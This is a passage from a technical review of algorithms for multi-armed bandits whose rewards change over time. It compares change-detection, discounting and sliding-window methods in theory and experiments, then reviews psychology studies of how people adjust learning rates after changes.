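The actual detector replaces ρ with another factor. *A Risk-Averse Framework for Non-Stationary Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Alami, Mahfoud and Achab, 2023) explains that this factor falls as observations accumulate and depends on the permitted probability of a false alarm. A smaller factor makes the detector slower to restart. If the factor were fixed at 0.001, the detector would restart on the seventh failure.

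For any chosen δ, the detector raises a false alarm with probability at most δ. Its detection delay, measured in observations, approaches the lowest any detector can achieve. These guarantees don't require the reward probabilities before or after a change to come from a known prior, so they can hold when the Bayesian change model is wrong.

Alami and colleagues run one such detector for each arm and reset only the arm on which it signals a change. They choose arms with a confidence-bound method that can account for risk as well as average reward. The learner also picks an arm at random on a fraction √(KΥ/T) of trials, and setting this fraction again requires knowing Υ. For binary rewards and changes above some minimum size, they derive a regret bound with two terms, one of order √(KΥT) and one of order Υ log T divided by the square of the smallest gap between the best arm and another.

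The constants in the choice rule are too large for short games. If the goal is the highest average reward, the exploration bonus for a binary arm exceeds the full reward range until the learner has played that arm more than 100,000 times.

### Which changes matter?

Many changes don't affect which arm the learner should play, such as when a bad arm gets worse or the best arm improves. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) therefore counts only changes of the best arm, S in total. Its algorithm, ArmSwitch, has regret of order √(KT(S + 1)) up to logarithmic factors and doesn't need S as an input.

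How much smaller S is than Υ depends on the kind of change. With ten arms and a uniform prior, a global change replaces the best arm 90% of the time, so the two numbers are similar. If arms change independently with ρ = 0.001, at least one arm changes on about 1% of trials, but a different arm becomes the best on only about 0.16%. In that case, counting only changes of the best arm lowers the bound by a factor of about 2.5.

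ArmSwitch builds on AdSwitch, the first algorithm with near-optimal regret that didn't need to know the number of changes. Both keep a set of good arms that may still be the best and a set of bad arms that they have ruled out. ArmSwitch works as follows:

1. The learner mostly chooses at random among the good arms, and moves an arm to the bad set once the outcomes show that another arm has been better at some point.
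2. From time to time, it tests a bad arm again. Detecting a small improvement ε takes about 1/ε² observations, so it schedules tests of many lengths, with long ones less often.
3. When no good arms remain, it concludes that the best arm has changed and starts again with all arms in the good set.

ArmSwitch limits the regret from long tests by scheduling them less often. A test for an improvement of 0.5 takes about four observations and one for an improvement of 0.1 takes about 100, but ArmSwitch starts the longer test only a fifth as often. The learner can also stop a test early if it shows that the arm is still bad.

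ArmSwitch doesn't reset when an arm's reward changes but the best arm stays the same. An arm's reward can therefore change between resets, so a simple average of its past outcomes could be misleading. Instead, ArmSwitch compares arms over periods in which the learner could have chosen either, accounting for the probability of choosing each.

Obtaining these guarantees can take a lot of computation. Besson and colleagues calculate that AdSwitch needs on the order of KT⁴ steps, or about 600 trillion per arm for a game of 5,000 trials. To simulate it, they had to check only some of the possible intervals.

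### Detection-augmented learning

MASTER, a more general method from 2021, runs an algorithm designed for stationary rewards and restarts it when the rewards are too low to be consistent with that algorithm's regret guarantee. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MASTER's thresholds are too high to detect changes in games of practical length, and that an error invalidates the published proof of its regret bound.

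*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) gives the details for reinforcement learning, where actions also affect the situations the learner faces later. MASTER's test would need at least 1.4 × 10^19 episodes before it could signal a change. The error concerns the schedule for running several copies of the algorithm, which depends on independent coin tosses. The proof conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of these tosses but still uses the original ones. According to the paper, removing the condition doesn't repair the proof.

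Detection-augmented learning (DAL) replaces MASTER's indirect test with a direct test for changes in average reward. Like GLR-klUCB, it combines a stationary algorithm, a change test and forced exploration, but each part can be replaced with an alternative. One option for the change test is the GLR test, which uses only the strongest evidence among the possible change times. Another adds up the evidence for all of them, which is closer to Bayesian averaging. DAL also works when arms share features, in which case sampling a few well-chosen arms can be enough to detect a change in any arm.

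If the stationary algorithm has regret of order c√n over n trials, DAL's regret is of order c√((Υ + 1)T) up to logarithms, as long as forced exploration doesn't add more regret than learning does. In effect, the learner incurs the regret of learning once in each stable period. DAL can be run without knowing Υ or the size of the changes, but the guarantee requires every change to be detectable and the changes to be far enough apart.

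The forced exploration in the theorem is very sparse. After each restart, the learner plays N test arms once each, then follows the stationary algorithm for the rest of a long cycle. The fraction of forced plays is √(kN)/(2√T log² T), where k again counts restarts. With ten test arms and T = 50,000, the first cycle would last about 166,000 trials, more than three times as long as the game. In experiments with a finite set of arms, the learner therefore also checks the outcomes of its ordinary choices for changes, which often reveals them sooner.

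Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL in nine kinds of bandit, mostly over 15 runs of 50,000 trials. Each game had a constant change probability, which produced about 9, 76 or 660 changes on average. DAL had lower regret than the competing methods, including some that received information about the changes in advance. Its advantage was largest when stable periods were long and narrowed when changes were frequent, because DAL missed more of them. The tests did not enforce the minimum spacing between changes that the theorem requires.

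DAL was the best method or close to it on nine benchmarks built from recorded data, including news clicks, stock prices and Covid treatments. The paper didn't compare DAL with a Bayesian learner that uses soft resets, so its results don't show which would do better.

A separate experiment with drifting rewards compared DAL with a discounting method that knew the true amount of drift. When the drift was slow, the discounting method had up to 7.3 times DAL's regret. When the drift was faster, discounting did better in two of the three kinds of bandit tested. Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest that slowly drifting rewards look almost constant over the period the learner relies on, so a few restarts are enough.

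The choice of which arms to test also affects how quickly DAL detects changes. In games with about nine changes in 50,000 trials, DAL detected about five, after an average delay of 1,624 trials, when it used only forced plays for detection and took the test arms in turn. Gerogiannis and colleagues then treated the choice of test arm as a separate bandit problem, in which the reward is evidence of a change. With this method, DAL detected about six changes, after an average delay of 1,030 trials, but its regret was about the same. Over a million trials, the method reduced the average delay from 7,482 to 3,288 trials and regret by 13%.

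## Which methods earn more in simulations and on recorded data?

Most regret bounds are too loose to rank methods in games of ordinary length, so researchers compare them in simulations and on recorded data. The results depend heavily on how rewards change and how researchers chose each method's settings.

### Change-Point Thompson Sampling

The most direct test of the change model against discounting comes from Mellor and Shapiro. Their algorithm, Change-Point Thompson Sampling, combines the list of run lengths with Thompson sampling. In the version for global changes, the learner does the following on each trial:

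1. Draw one run length at random, according to the current weights.
2. For every arm, draw a value from the Beta distribution stored under that run length, and play the arm with the highest draw.
3. Use the outcome to update the run-length weights and the played arm's counts.
4. If the list has reached its maximum length, shorten it by stratified resampling.

All arms share the run length from the first step, but in the per-arm version each arm has its own list and its own draw.

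Mellor and Shapiro ran 100 games of a million trials each. In the first test, all arms changed together with probability 0.0001 per trial, or about 100 times per game. In the second, each arm changed independently. The table gives the average loss per game in thousands.

| Method | All arms change together | Arms change independently |
|---|---|---|
| Global version | 5.9 | 13.8 |
| Global version, ρ learned | 6.7 | 13.8 |
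| Per-arm version | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| Per-arm version, ρ learned for each arm | 29.4 | 30.8 |
| Discounted UCB | 15.5 | 16.8 |
| UCB | 178.3 | 175.1 |
| Random choice | 333.1 | 336.4 |

The paper labels these figures as mistakes, meaning choices of a wrong arm, but they are almost certainly lost reward. Random play among K arms picks a wrong one with probability (K − 1)/K, which is at least one half, so it would make at least 500,000 mistakes in a million trials, not 333,100. Lost reward fits that figure if there were five arms, because the best of five uniformly drawn reward probabilities averages 5/6 and a random choice averages 1/2, a loss of 1/3 per trial. The earlier figures of 67,000 for the learner that updates only the arm it plays and 13,000 for the full per-arm algorithm come from the second test, so they also measure lost reward.

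In the first test, the global version lost about 59 per change, compared with 155 for discounted UCB and nearly 1,800 for ordinary UCB. The lead over discounted UCB was much smaller when arms changed independently. Assuming global changes in that case raised the loss only from 13.0 to 13.8, while assuming independent changes when they were global raised it from 5.9 to 12.1.

The global version lost only a little more when it had to learn ρ. When the per-arm version had to learn a separate ρ for each arm, it lost almost twice as much as discounted UCB. Mellor and Shapiro suspect that it didn't learn these rates quickly enough.

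The comparison has two weaknesses. Mellor and Shapiro tuned all settings on a different set of problems, from a 2006 competition, so the discount factor may have been far from the best one for changes 10,000 trials apart. They also did not test a sliding-window method or a discounted version of Thompson sampling. Their algorithm differs from discounted UCB in its choice rule as well as its memory, so better handling of changes may explain only part of the gap.

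### Rewards that cycle or drift

The methods ranked differently on the six problems of the 2006 PASCAL challenge itself. Rewards were constant in one problem and mostly periodic in the others. Lower scores are better. The "best-arm variant" is a modified global version.

| Problem | Global version | Best-arm variant | Per-arm version | Discounted UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
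| Frequent Swap | 27.9 | 12.5 | 13.7 | 10.1 |
| Long Gaussians | 4.4 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Daily Variation | 17.1 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| Weekly Variation | 8.2 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Weekly Close Variation | 8.9 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Total | 67.2 | 35.8 | 39.6 | 35.7 |

Discounted UCB did worst of these four when nothing changed, because it kept exploring, but its total was only slightly more than half the global version's. Two problems, Frequent Swap and Daily Variation, account for 27 of the 31.5 points of difference between the two totals.

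In the best-arm variant, the learner still keeps one shared list of run lengths. When it adds a new run length, it gives the unplayed arms the counts stored under another run length, picked at random, instead of returning them to the prior. This works badly if every arm has changed, and the variant lost 30.5 thousand in the global test, five times as much as the full model. When rewards vary smoothly, the old records of the other arms are often still roughly right, which probably explains why the variant did so much better in the competition.

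The winner of the competition, Adapt-EvE, uses a test to detect changes. Its two published versions scored 34.7 and 37.7, so it did about as well as discounted UCB. Mellor and Shapiro could not reproduce this performance with their own code and left Adapt-EvE out of their other tests.

In another experiment, rewards followed a random walk. All seven versions of Change-Point Thompson Sampling with a published score beat discounted UCB, although none models drift. The best version, which learns ρ for each arm and updates only the arm it plays, lost 94.8 thousand, compared with 162.4 thousand for discounted UCB and 194.5 thousand for UCB.

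This is weak evidence that the change model copes with slow drift, because the random walk was very fast. With a variance of 0.03 per step, an arm typically moves by half of the possible range within about ten trials. Rewards that move this fast behave much like rewards that jump often. A discount factor tuned on daily and weekly cycles was probably too close to 1 to follow them.

### News clicks and exchange rates

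Mellor and Shapiro's first recorded dataset was a log from Yahoo's front page, which records whether each visitor clicked on the top news story. In each run, the learner chose among five articles. The log contains an outcome only for the article the visitor saw, so the simulation skipped every entry where the learner picked a different one.

Here the scores really are shares of wrong choices, since random play is wrong four times out of five and scores 0.800. The best-arm variant scored lowest at 0.443, followed by the full global version at 0.489, UCB at 0.526 and discounted UCB at 0.568. With standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, the best-arm variant's lead over discounted UCB is fairly clear, but its lead over ordinary UCB could be chance. The data therefore don't show convincingly that any kind of forgetting helped. The measure is also crude, because choosing an article almost as popular as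 the best one counts as a full mistake.

In the exchange-rate test, the two arms were bets that a currency pair would rise or fall over the next 100 price records, a period of 200 minutes. A correct bet earned a reward of 1, and a wrong bet or an unchanged price earned 0. Over about a million trials, the global version with a learned ρ made 348,000 errors, discounted UCB made 606,000 and random choice made 623,000.

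These results don't mean that the algorithm can predict currency markets. Successive bets cover periods that share 99 of their 100 steps, so the winning direction rarely changes between trials. Even if prices followed a random walk, the winning direction would reverse only about once in 22 trials. A learner that sees each outcome before its next bet, as in an ordinary bandit, can therefore do well by repeating whatever has just won, but a real trader would have to wait 200 minutes for each outcome.

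The test resembles a bandit with frequent, sudden and global changes, which suits the change model, but a method with a short enough memory should also do well on it. Discounted UCB barely beat random choice, which suggests that its settings were wrong for this problem rather than that discounting itself is unsuitable.

### Tests of discounting and windows

The papers that introduced or analysed the forgetting methods mostly compare them with each other. Garivier and Moulines used a three-armed game of 10,000 trials. The first two arms had reward probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 throughout. The third arm's probability was 0.4, except between trials 3,000 and 5,000, when it was 0.9.

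Sliding-window UCB and discounted UCB performed almost equally well, and both adapted faster overall than ordinary UCB and EXP3.S. Ordinary UCB did best at first. It also reacted quickly when the third arm improved, because it had rarely played that arm, so the arm's exploration bonus was still large. It was then very slow to leave the arm after the arm got worse. After 2,000 plays with an average reward of 0.9, an arm needs about 8,000 more at 0.4 before its overall average falls to 0.5, and only 5,000 trials were left.

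The discount factor of 0.9975 and the window of about 1,200 trials suited the problem, and both were based on the length of the game. In a second test, one arm stayed at 0.5 while the other moved smoothly between 0.1 and 0.9. The window and discounting versions again performed almost equally well, and both beat the other two methods.

Raj and Kalyani tested discounted Thompson sampling in three environments with four arms. In two, the reward probabilities followed smooth waves with periods of 100 and 1,000 trials. In the third, all the probabilities started at zero and jumped one after another to 0.10, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.90, then all fell back to zero after 250 trials and started again. An optimistic version of the method, which replaces draws below the belief's mean with the mean, did best in all three. In the environment with jumps, discounted UCB performed almost the same as ordinary discounted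 Thompson sampling.

The results of these comparisons partly reflect the settings chosen for each method. For their own method, discounted Thompson sampling, Raj and Kalyani used discount factors of 0.40, 0.75 and 0.60, depending on the environment, which give a memory of two to four outcomes. For discounted UCB, they used the formula from regret theory, which gave factors of 0.95 to 0.98 and a memory of 20 to 63 outcomes. The best factor was also hard to guess. In the environment with jumps, discounted Thompson sampling had its highest regret at a factor of 0.95, and did better even when it kept all the evidence. When Raj and Kalyani added arms to this environment without changing the settings, their method lost its advantage.

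In 2020, Trovò and colleagues reported that sliding-window Thompson sampling performed much better than earlier methods. Fiandri and colleagues later tested it with ten arms over 50,000 trials, during which the best arm changed three times, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Ordinary Thompson sampling did best until the first change, but the sliding-window version had the lowest regret from about trial 12,000 onwards. It also beat sliding-window UCB.

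Fiandri and colleagues then varied the window length. Their formula, 4√(T ln T), gives a window of about 2,900 trials, and no other length they tried did better when rewards changed abruptly. A window of nine trials made the learner explore far too much. When rewards changed smoothly, the larger windows all gave similar regret, but ordinary Thompson sampling, which uses all past rewards, did much worse. The window length may therefore not need to be precise, as long as it isn't very short.

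None of these experiments included a learner that infers reward changes or tests for them. Some included REXP3, which restarts on a fixed schedule and was among the worst methods in the experiments by Fiandri and colleagues.

### Recorded rewards with artificial changes

Researchers can also take real rewards and add the changes themselves, so that they know the best arm on every trial. Chen (2025) did this with two data sets in *An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms*. In the first, the arms were nine groups of users from the film site MovieLens, and the reward was a randomly drawn rating from 1 to 5 stars. In the second, the arms were 80 products from a Japanese fashion shop, and the reward was a click. Four times in 100,000 trials, the two best arms swapped rewards with the two worst.

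Chen also tested a hybrid that calculates two UCB scores for each arm, one with discounting and one with a window, and uses the higher score. The table gives the total regret on the film ratings.

| Method | No changes | Four swaps | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 4,718 | 5,763 | 5,612 |
| Discounted UCB | 5,289 | 6,377 | 6,126 |
| Sliding-window UCB | 1,525 | 4,299 | 2,473 |
| Hybrid, higher score | 2,105 | 2,511 | 3,187 |

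Chen concludes that discounting fundamentally fails to learn, because its regret keeps growing steadily even when the rewards don't change. Any learner with a constant discount factor has this problem to some extent, because its uncertainty never disappears. How much it matters depends on the factor, and Chen did not search for a good one. The finding also conflicts with that of Garivier and Moulines, who gave both discounting and sliding windows suitable settings and saw hardly any difference between them.

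The window may have succeeded by exploring less rather than by forgetting, since it lost only a third as much as ordinary UCB even when forgetting could not help. Chen gave each arm its own window, so an unplayed arm keeps all its outcomes and its exploration bonus hardly grows. In the usual design, an unplayed arm's outcomes expire, so the learner has to try it again.

Chen set the window length from the number of changes, which a learner wouldn't normally know, and averaged over only three runs. The methods were much closer on the click data, where the window version had a regret of 1,772 with four swaps and both ordinary and discounted UCB had about 2,180. Chen suggests that better exploration may matter more there than better forgetting, because clicks are so rare that a learner struggles to find the best of 80 products even when nothing changes.

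### Seventeen methods on the same games

The broadest comparison, by Gulati and colleagues, covers change tests, run-length inference, discounting and windows. They call it a replay suite, but the rewards are simulated. They took nine kinds of changing bandit from the literature, including smooth waves, global and per-arm jumps, random drift and mixtures of these. They simulated each kind with 4 arms for 2,500 trials and with 32 arms for 20,000 trials. They ran all 17 methods on the same 4,500 games, 250 for each of the 18 combinations of kind and size.

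GLR-klUCB, which restarts when a test detects a change, had the best average rank (3.1 out of 17). Sliding-window UCB came second (3.8) but had the lowest average regret. M-UCB, which also tests for changes, came next (4.7), followed by discounted UCB (5.7) and the global version of Change-Point Thompson Sampling (5.8). Ordinary Thompson sampling was second to last, ahead of REXP3.

The next table arranges some of the results by memory and choice rule. It gives the regret per trial, averaged over all 18 combinations.

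| How the learner forgets | With UCB | With Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for changes or infers them | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| Sliding window | 0.100 | 0.133 |
| Discounting | 0.111 | 0.143 |

Inferring changes did best among the Thompson sampling methods, while the window did slightly better than the change test among the UCB methods. The choice rule mattered at least as much as the type of memory, since switching from Thompson sampling to UCB lowered regret in every row. This is a reason to be careful with older comparisons, such as Mellor and Shapiro's, that changed both the choice rule and the memory at once. In the experiments described earlier, Marković and colleagues gave the learners the same memory and varied only the choice rule.

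The ranking also changed with the number of arms. With 4 arms, discounted UCB had the lowest regret of all 17 methods, at 0.097. With 32 arms, its regret rose to 0.126, while sliding-window UCB's regret hardly changed. The games with more arms were also longer and had different reward paths, so the number of arms may not be the only cause.

Gulati and colleagues implemented all the methods themselves, using the recommended settings. They didn't tune any method on these games, but they acknowledge that some methods may have been tuned more than others during development. The published ranking also averages over all nine kinds of bandit. Only one of these, the kind with global jumps, matches the model behind the global version of Change-Point Thompson Sampling, and the study did not include the per-arm version.

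### Does it pay to wait for evidence?

Gulati and colleagues also tested whether a learner should wait for strong evidence of a change before forgetting. The forgetful learner switches to its short-memory belief, discounted by 0.995 per trial, as soon as recent outcomes conflict with the long record. A more cautious version switches only once the evidence ratio for a change in that arm reaches 20 times the number of arms, or 80 to 1 with four arms.

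| Regret per trial | No changes | New simulations with changes | Bandits from the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history only | 0.0116 | 0.0494 | 0.2157 |
| Forgets without waiting | 0.0294 | 0.0540 | 0.1414 |
| Waits for evidence | 0.0116 | 0.0390 | 0.1530 |

Waiting for an arm to reach the threshold before forgetting added practically no regret when rewards never changed, because only one arm reached it in 1,820 games. Compared with forgetting at once, waiting reduced regret by 28% in the new simulations with changes but increased it by 8% in the bandits from the literature.

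The frequency of change may explain this reversal. In several of the new simulations, an arm changes only once or a few times. In the simulations with global jumps from the literature, rewards change about 50 times per game, so a learner that waits for strong evidence may often react late. Gerogiannis and colleagues likewise consider restarts after a test most natural when changes are rare but large. Gulati and colleagues caution that their comparison can't identify the cause. Even within the new simulations, waiting for strong evidence was slightly worse with 4 arms and clearly better with 8 or more.

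Replacing the evidence ratio with the practical version of the GLR test gave almost the same regret in both sets of changing bandits. The stricter version of the GLR test, which has a proven limit on false alarms for any fixed reward probability, had higher regret in both.

### The results side by side

The margins below use each study's own units, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Environment | Winner | Margin | Did the winner's assumptions match? |
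|---|---|---|---|
| Rare jumps, all arms together | Change-Point Thompson Sampling, global | 5.9 against 15.5 for discounted UCB | Yes |
| Jumps, each arm independently | Change-Point Thompson Sampling, per-arm | 13.0 against 16.8 for discounted UCB | Yes |
| Fast random walk | Change-Point Thompson Sampling, per-arm best-arm variant with learned ρ | 94.8 against 162.4 for discounted UCB | No |
| 2006 competition | Adapt-EvE | 34.7 against 35.7 for discounted UCB | Partly; most rewards changed periodically |
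| Yahoo news clicks | Change-Point Thompson Sampling, global best-arm variant | 44% wrong choices against 53% for UCB and 57% for discounted UCB | Unknown |
| Exchange rates | Change-Point Thompson Sampling, global with learned ρ | 348 against 606 for discounted UCB | Mostly; both arms reverse together |
| Three arms, two jumps | Sliding-window UCB, with discounted UCB almost level | Very small | Yes, with suitable settings |
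| Four arms, smooth waves | Optimistic discounted Thompson sampling | Shown in graphs | No explicit model; discount factor set for each environment |
| Ten arms, three changes of best arm | Sliding-window Thompson sampling | Shown in graphs | Yes, with a suitable window |
| Film ratings, four swaps | Hybrid of window and discounting | 2,511 against 4,299 for the window alone | Yes; the window length used the number of changes |
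| Nine kinds of simulated bandit | Sliding-window UCB by regret, GLR-klUCB by rank | 0.100 against 0.105 | Only in some of the nine |

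## Do people's choices look like resetting or like steady discounting?

Psychologists distinguish resetting from discounting mainly by the learning rate, the fraction of each prediction error that a person adds to their estimate. A fixed learning rate is a form of discounting. Under the change model, the learning rate should jump after surprising outcomes and then settle, while confidence should drop and then recover.

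People's learning rates rise after changes, but the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which people only predict what comes next. Fewer experiments use true bandits, in which people choose an arm and see only that arm's outcome, and the results of these experiments depend on what the experimenters told the participants.

### Stable and volatile rewards

Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, asked 18 people to choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. On each trial exactly one colour was correct, and participants saw in advance how many points each would earn. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the better colour switched every 30 or 40 trials and was correct 80% of the time. Half the participants started with the volatile phase.

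The learning rates that best fitted people's choices were higher in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first, and were close to those of a Bayesian learner that estimates how quickly rewards are changing. Behrens and colleagues compared two versions of this learner with fixed learning rates. In the table, "close choices" are those where the expected payoffs differed by less than five points.

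| Model | Learning rates fitted to the data | Choices predicted | Close choices predicted | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, rewards drift | None | 87% | 76% | −1,432 |
| Bayesian, rewards jump | None | 87% | 76% | −1,435 |
| Fixed rate for each person and phase | 36 | 86% | 73% | −1,478 |
| Fixed rate for each person | 18 | 85% | 69% | −1,516 |

The Bayesian learner predicted people's choices best, even though the fixed-rate models had the advantage of learning rates fitted to the participants. But the margin was small. The average log likelihood over all 5,220 choices corresponds to a probability of about 0.76 for the chosen colour under the Bayesian models, and 0.75 with a separate fixed rate for each phase. The two Bayesian versions predicted different choices on only 9 of 580 trials, so the experiment can't show whether people expected jumps or drift.

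A higher average learning rate in the volatile phase also doesn't show that people respond to individual changes, because it could come from faster discounting throughout that phase. Foucault and Meyniel mention that people could also mostly repeat their choices in stable conditions and switch after each loss in volatile ones. The task also isn't a full bandit. Exactly one colour is correct, so each outcome reveals what the other colour would have paid, and people have no reason to explore.

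A later paper, *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, also found that the average learning rate rose with volatility, from 0.39 with none to 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility.

### Measuring the learning rate on every trial

When people only make choices, researchers have to estimate a learning rate from many trials at once. If people report a prediction after every outcome, researchers can calculate the rate for each trial directly. Matthew Nassar (2012), in *A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference*, describes an experiment of this kind, first published with colleagues in 2010. (This is not the Nassar who developed Bayes with Adaptive Memory.)

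Thirty people did one or both of two tasks in which they tried to predict the next number in a series between 0 and 300. The numbers scattered around an average that jumped about every 25 trials. Participants knew the process would change, but not when. Each new prediction had to lie between the old one and the latest number, which kept the learning rate between 0 and 1.

People's learning rates covered this whole range. They rose when the average jumped, and a given error raised them more when the numbers usually had little scatter. The timing of these rises made predictions more accurate. When Nassar shuffled each person's learning rates across trials, the average error typically grew by 2.6 points. In the second task, people also marked a range they thought had an 85% chance of containing the next number. These ranges were widest after a jump and then gradually narrowed.

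Nassar explains this pattern with a simplified Bayesian model that keeps a single estimate of the run length. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives its learning rate as

learning rate = γ_t + (1 − γ_t)u_t

where γ_t is again the posterior change probability. The second quantity, u_t, is the learner's relative uncertainty, which is high when it has seen few numbers since the last change. After ten numbers from the same source, for example, u_t is 1/11. If the next number is so surprising that γ_t is 0.9, the learning rate jumps to 0.91. The estimated run length then drops to two, so the learning rates for the next three unsurprising numbers are about 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20. People's learning rates also fell gradually after a jump.

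People's average learning rates ranged from 0.07 to 0.71. In the model, this variation comes from different assumptions about how often changes happen. Nassar also added a setting that controls how strongly surprise affects γ_t. A value of zero fixes the learning rate, and a value of one gives the original model. Nassar set it below one to match people's behaviour more closely, which places that behaviour between steady discounting and the full change model.

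Foucault and Meyniel tested whether people also adapt when each outcome is only weak evidence of a change. They gave 96 participants both their snowball task and their task with binary outcomes. In the snowball task, the learning rate rose almost to 1 on the first observation after a change and quickly fell again. With binary outcomes, it rose less sharply but was still above its earlier level on the eighth observation.

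The learning rate also rose for different reasons in the two tasks, as it does for an ideal learner. In the snowball task, the change probability had a standardized effect of 0.43 on the learning rate, and the person's prior uncertainty had an effect of 0.14. With binary outcomes, the effects were 0.07 and 0.15. People therefore seem to adapt to changes in success probabilities by growing more uncertain over several outcomes rather than by suddenly resetting.

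### A test based on confidence

A rise in the learning rate after a change isn't conclusive evidence against steady discounting. Heilbron and Meyniel (2019), in *Confidence resets reveal hierarchical adaptive learning in humans*, simulated a learner that forgets at a constant rate and found that its measured learning rate also rose after changes, though less than under the change model.

A learner's measured learning rate can rise after a sudden change even if the learner forgets at a constant rate. Suppose a learner with a discount factor of 0.95 and a uniform prior has seen many outcomes and now estimates a success probability of 0.9. Forgetting pulls the estimate slightly towards 0.5, which enlarges the correction after a failure and reduces it after a success. The measured learning rate is therefore 0.047 after a failure and 0.027 after a success. If the true probability drops from 0.9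 to 0.1, failures become much more common, and the average learning rate on the next trial rises from 0.029 to 0.045.

Heilbron and Meyniel therefore looked for behaviour that constant forgetting could not produce. Twenty-three people followed long sequences of two stimuli, A and B. One hidden probability determined how often A followed A, and another how often B followed B. Participants knew that both probabilities always changed at the same time. They occasionally estimated the probability of the next stimulus and rated their confidence in that estimate.

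Suppose A has rarely repeated, and then ten As appear in a row. This suggests that both probabilities have changed, so a learner using the change model also becomes less sure how often B repeats, even without new evidence about B. A learner that forgets steadily also loses some confidence about B during a run of As, because its evidence about B is getting older, but it loses the same amount whether or not the run is surprising.

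On a scale from 0 to 1, people's confidence about the other stimulus fell by 0.12 after suspicious runs and by only 0.02 after ordinary ones. In a control experiment, 21 other people saw sequences in which the two probabilities changed independently, and the type of run made no significant difference, as the change model predicts. This makes it less likely that surprise lowers confidence in general, though the difference between the two experiments was only just significant (p = 0.048).

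The result is strong evidence that people can infer a shared change, much as a bandit learner that assumes global changes becomes unsure about every arm. But participants made no choices for reward, and Heilbron and Meyniel acknowledge that asking for confidence ratings may have encouraged more sophisticated reasoning. They also found no clear sign that people's probability estimates moved back towards 0.5 after suspicious runs, although even the ideal learner showed this effect only weakly.

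### Six arms with unannounced jumps

Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, used a true bandit with three blue and three red arms. Participants made about 500 choices. Each time they chose a blue arm, they won one Swiss franc, lost one or got nothing. For red arms, the stakes were two francs. From time to time, the outcome probabilities of all arms of one colour jumped together.

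*Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, a later study of the same task, puts the chance of a jump at 1/16 per trial for blue arms and 1/4 for red arms. A game of 500 trials would contain about 31 blue jumps and 125 red ones. The later study also describes each jump as an exchange of two outcome probabilities, whereas Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts report that the probabilities took new values. If the probabilities were only exchanged, resetting to the prior would discard useful information.

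Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts compared a Bayesian model with reinforcement learning that has one fixed learning rate for each colour, and with the Pearce–Hall rule, in which the learning rate depends on the size of recent errors. The Bayesian model uses a soft reset closely related to variational SMiLe. Of the three, it best fitted earlier data from 62 people who knew that jumps would occur. New experiments then varied the instructions.

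| What the instructions covered | Participants | Better fit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rules of the game | 43 | No significant difference |
| How rewards arise, but not the jumps | 32 | Fixed learning rates, by a small margin |
| How rewards arise, including the jumps | 30 | Bayesian model |

Few of the 75 participants who weren't told about the jumps noticed them, even though the experimenters had invited them to look for features missing from the instructions. One person kept choosing an arm through several bad outcomes because it had been the good one. This person apparently treated a possible change as bad luck, as a learner that assumes fixed rewards would.

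Practice may explain part of the effect of the instructions, because people from the first group could also take part in the other two experiments. It is also hard to attribute the Bayesian model's better fit to resetting alone, because that model updates beliefs about unplayed arms, while the reinforcement learning model updates only the arm just played. A fairer test would include a model that discounts every arm at a constant rate, as discounted Thompson sampling does.

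The Bayesian model fit people's choices worse with a bonus for uncertain arms and better with a penalty. People in this task therefore tended to avoid the arms they knew least about, which is the opposite of what UCB does. By contrast, the best-fitting model of rats' choices in *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate* gave uncertain options a bonus.

### More evidence from choices

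The rats' learning rates were also higher in the first ten trials of a block than in the last ten, across 2,630 blocks. This suggests that the rats learned faster when conditions were new, but it doesn't show that they inferred a change. Animal evidence on how volatility affects learning rates is less consistent. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (2025) notes that some studies found higher learning rates in volatile conditions and others found lower ones. Fixed learning rates were enough to fit the paper's own data, in which conditions changed only after thousands of trials.

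People may also mistake noise for change. In a choice experiment reported in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025), people's learning rates rose with volatility, but noise had no overall effect on them. An ideal learner would learn more slowly when outcomes are noisier, but when volatility was low, noisier outcomes made people learn faster.

A learning rate can also vary without any inference about sudden changes. *Beyond reward learning deficits* (2025), a study of early psychosis, found that a Kalman filter explained bandit choices better than reinforcement learning with fixed learning rates. A Kalman filter's learning rate rises with uncertainty about the rewards, but the standard filter models rewards as drifting, and a surprising outcome doesn't make it discount past rewards more.

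### What a better fit leaves open

People may respond to changes as a Bayesian learner would while using a much simpler method. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) combines a few rules, each with a fixed learning rate, and shifts weight between slow and fast rules as the evidence for a recent change grows or fades. This mixture matched people's performance in a prediction task without a full list of run lengths. Heilbron and Meyniel suggest that even their confidence result could come from two steadily forgetting counters, as long as a shared signal makes both forget faster when either indicates a change.

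Another possible explanation for some of people's flexibility is noise in the learning process. Random errors in updating make estimates and choices more variable, which can help a person move away from an outdated belief. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (2023) found that these errors vary with the conditions, apparently without people intending it. Noise may therefore help people adapt in bandits, but it probably can't explain Foucault and Meyniel's results. They simulated learners with constant noise and with noise that grew with the prediction error, and neither reproduced the changes in people's learning rates.

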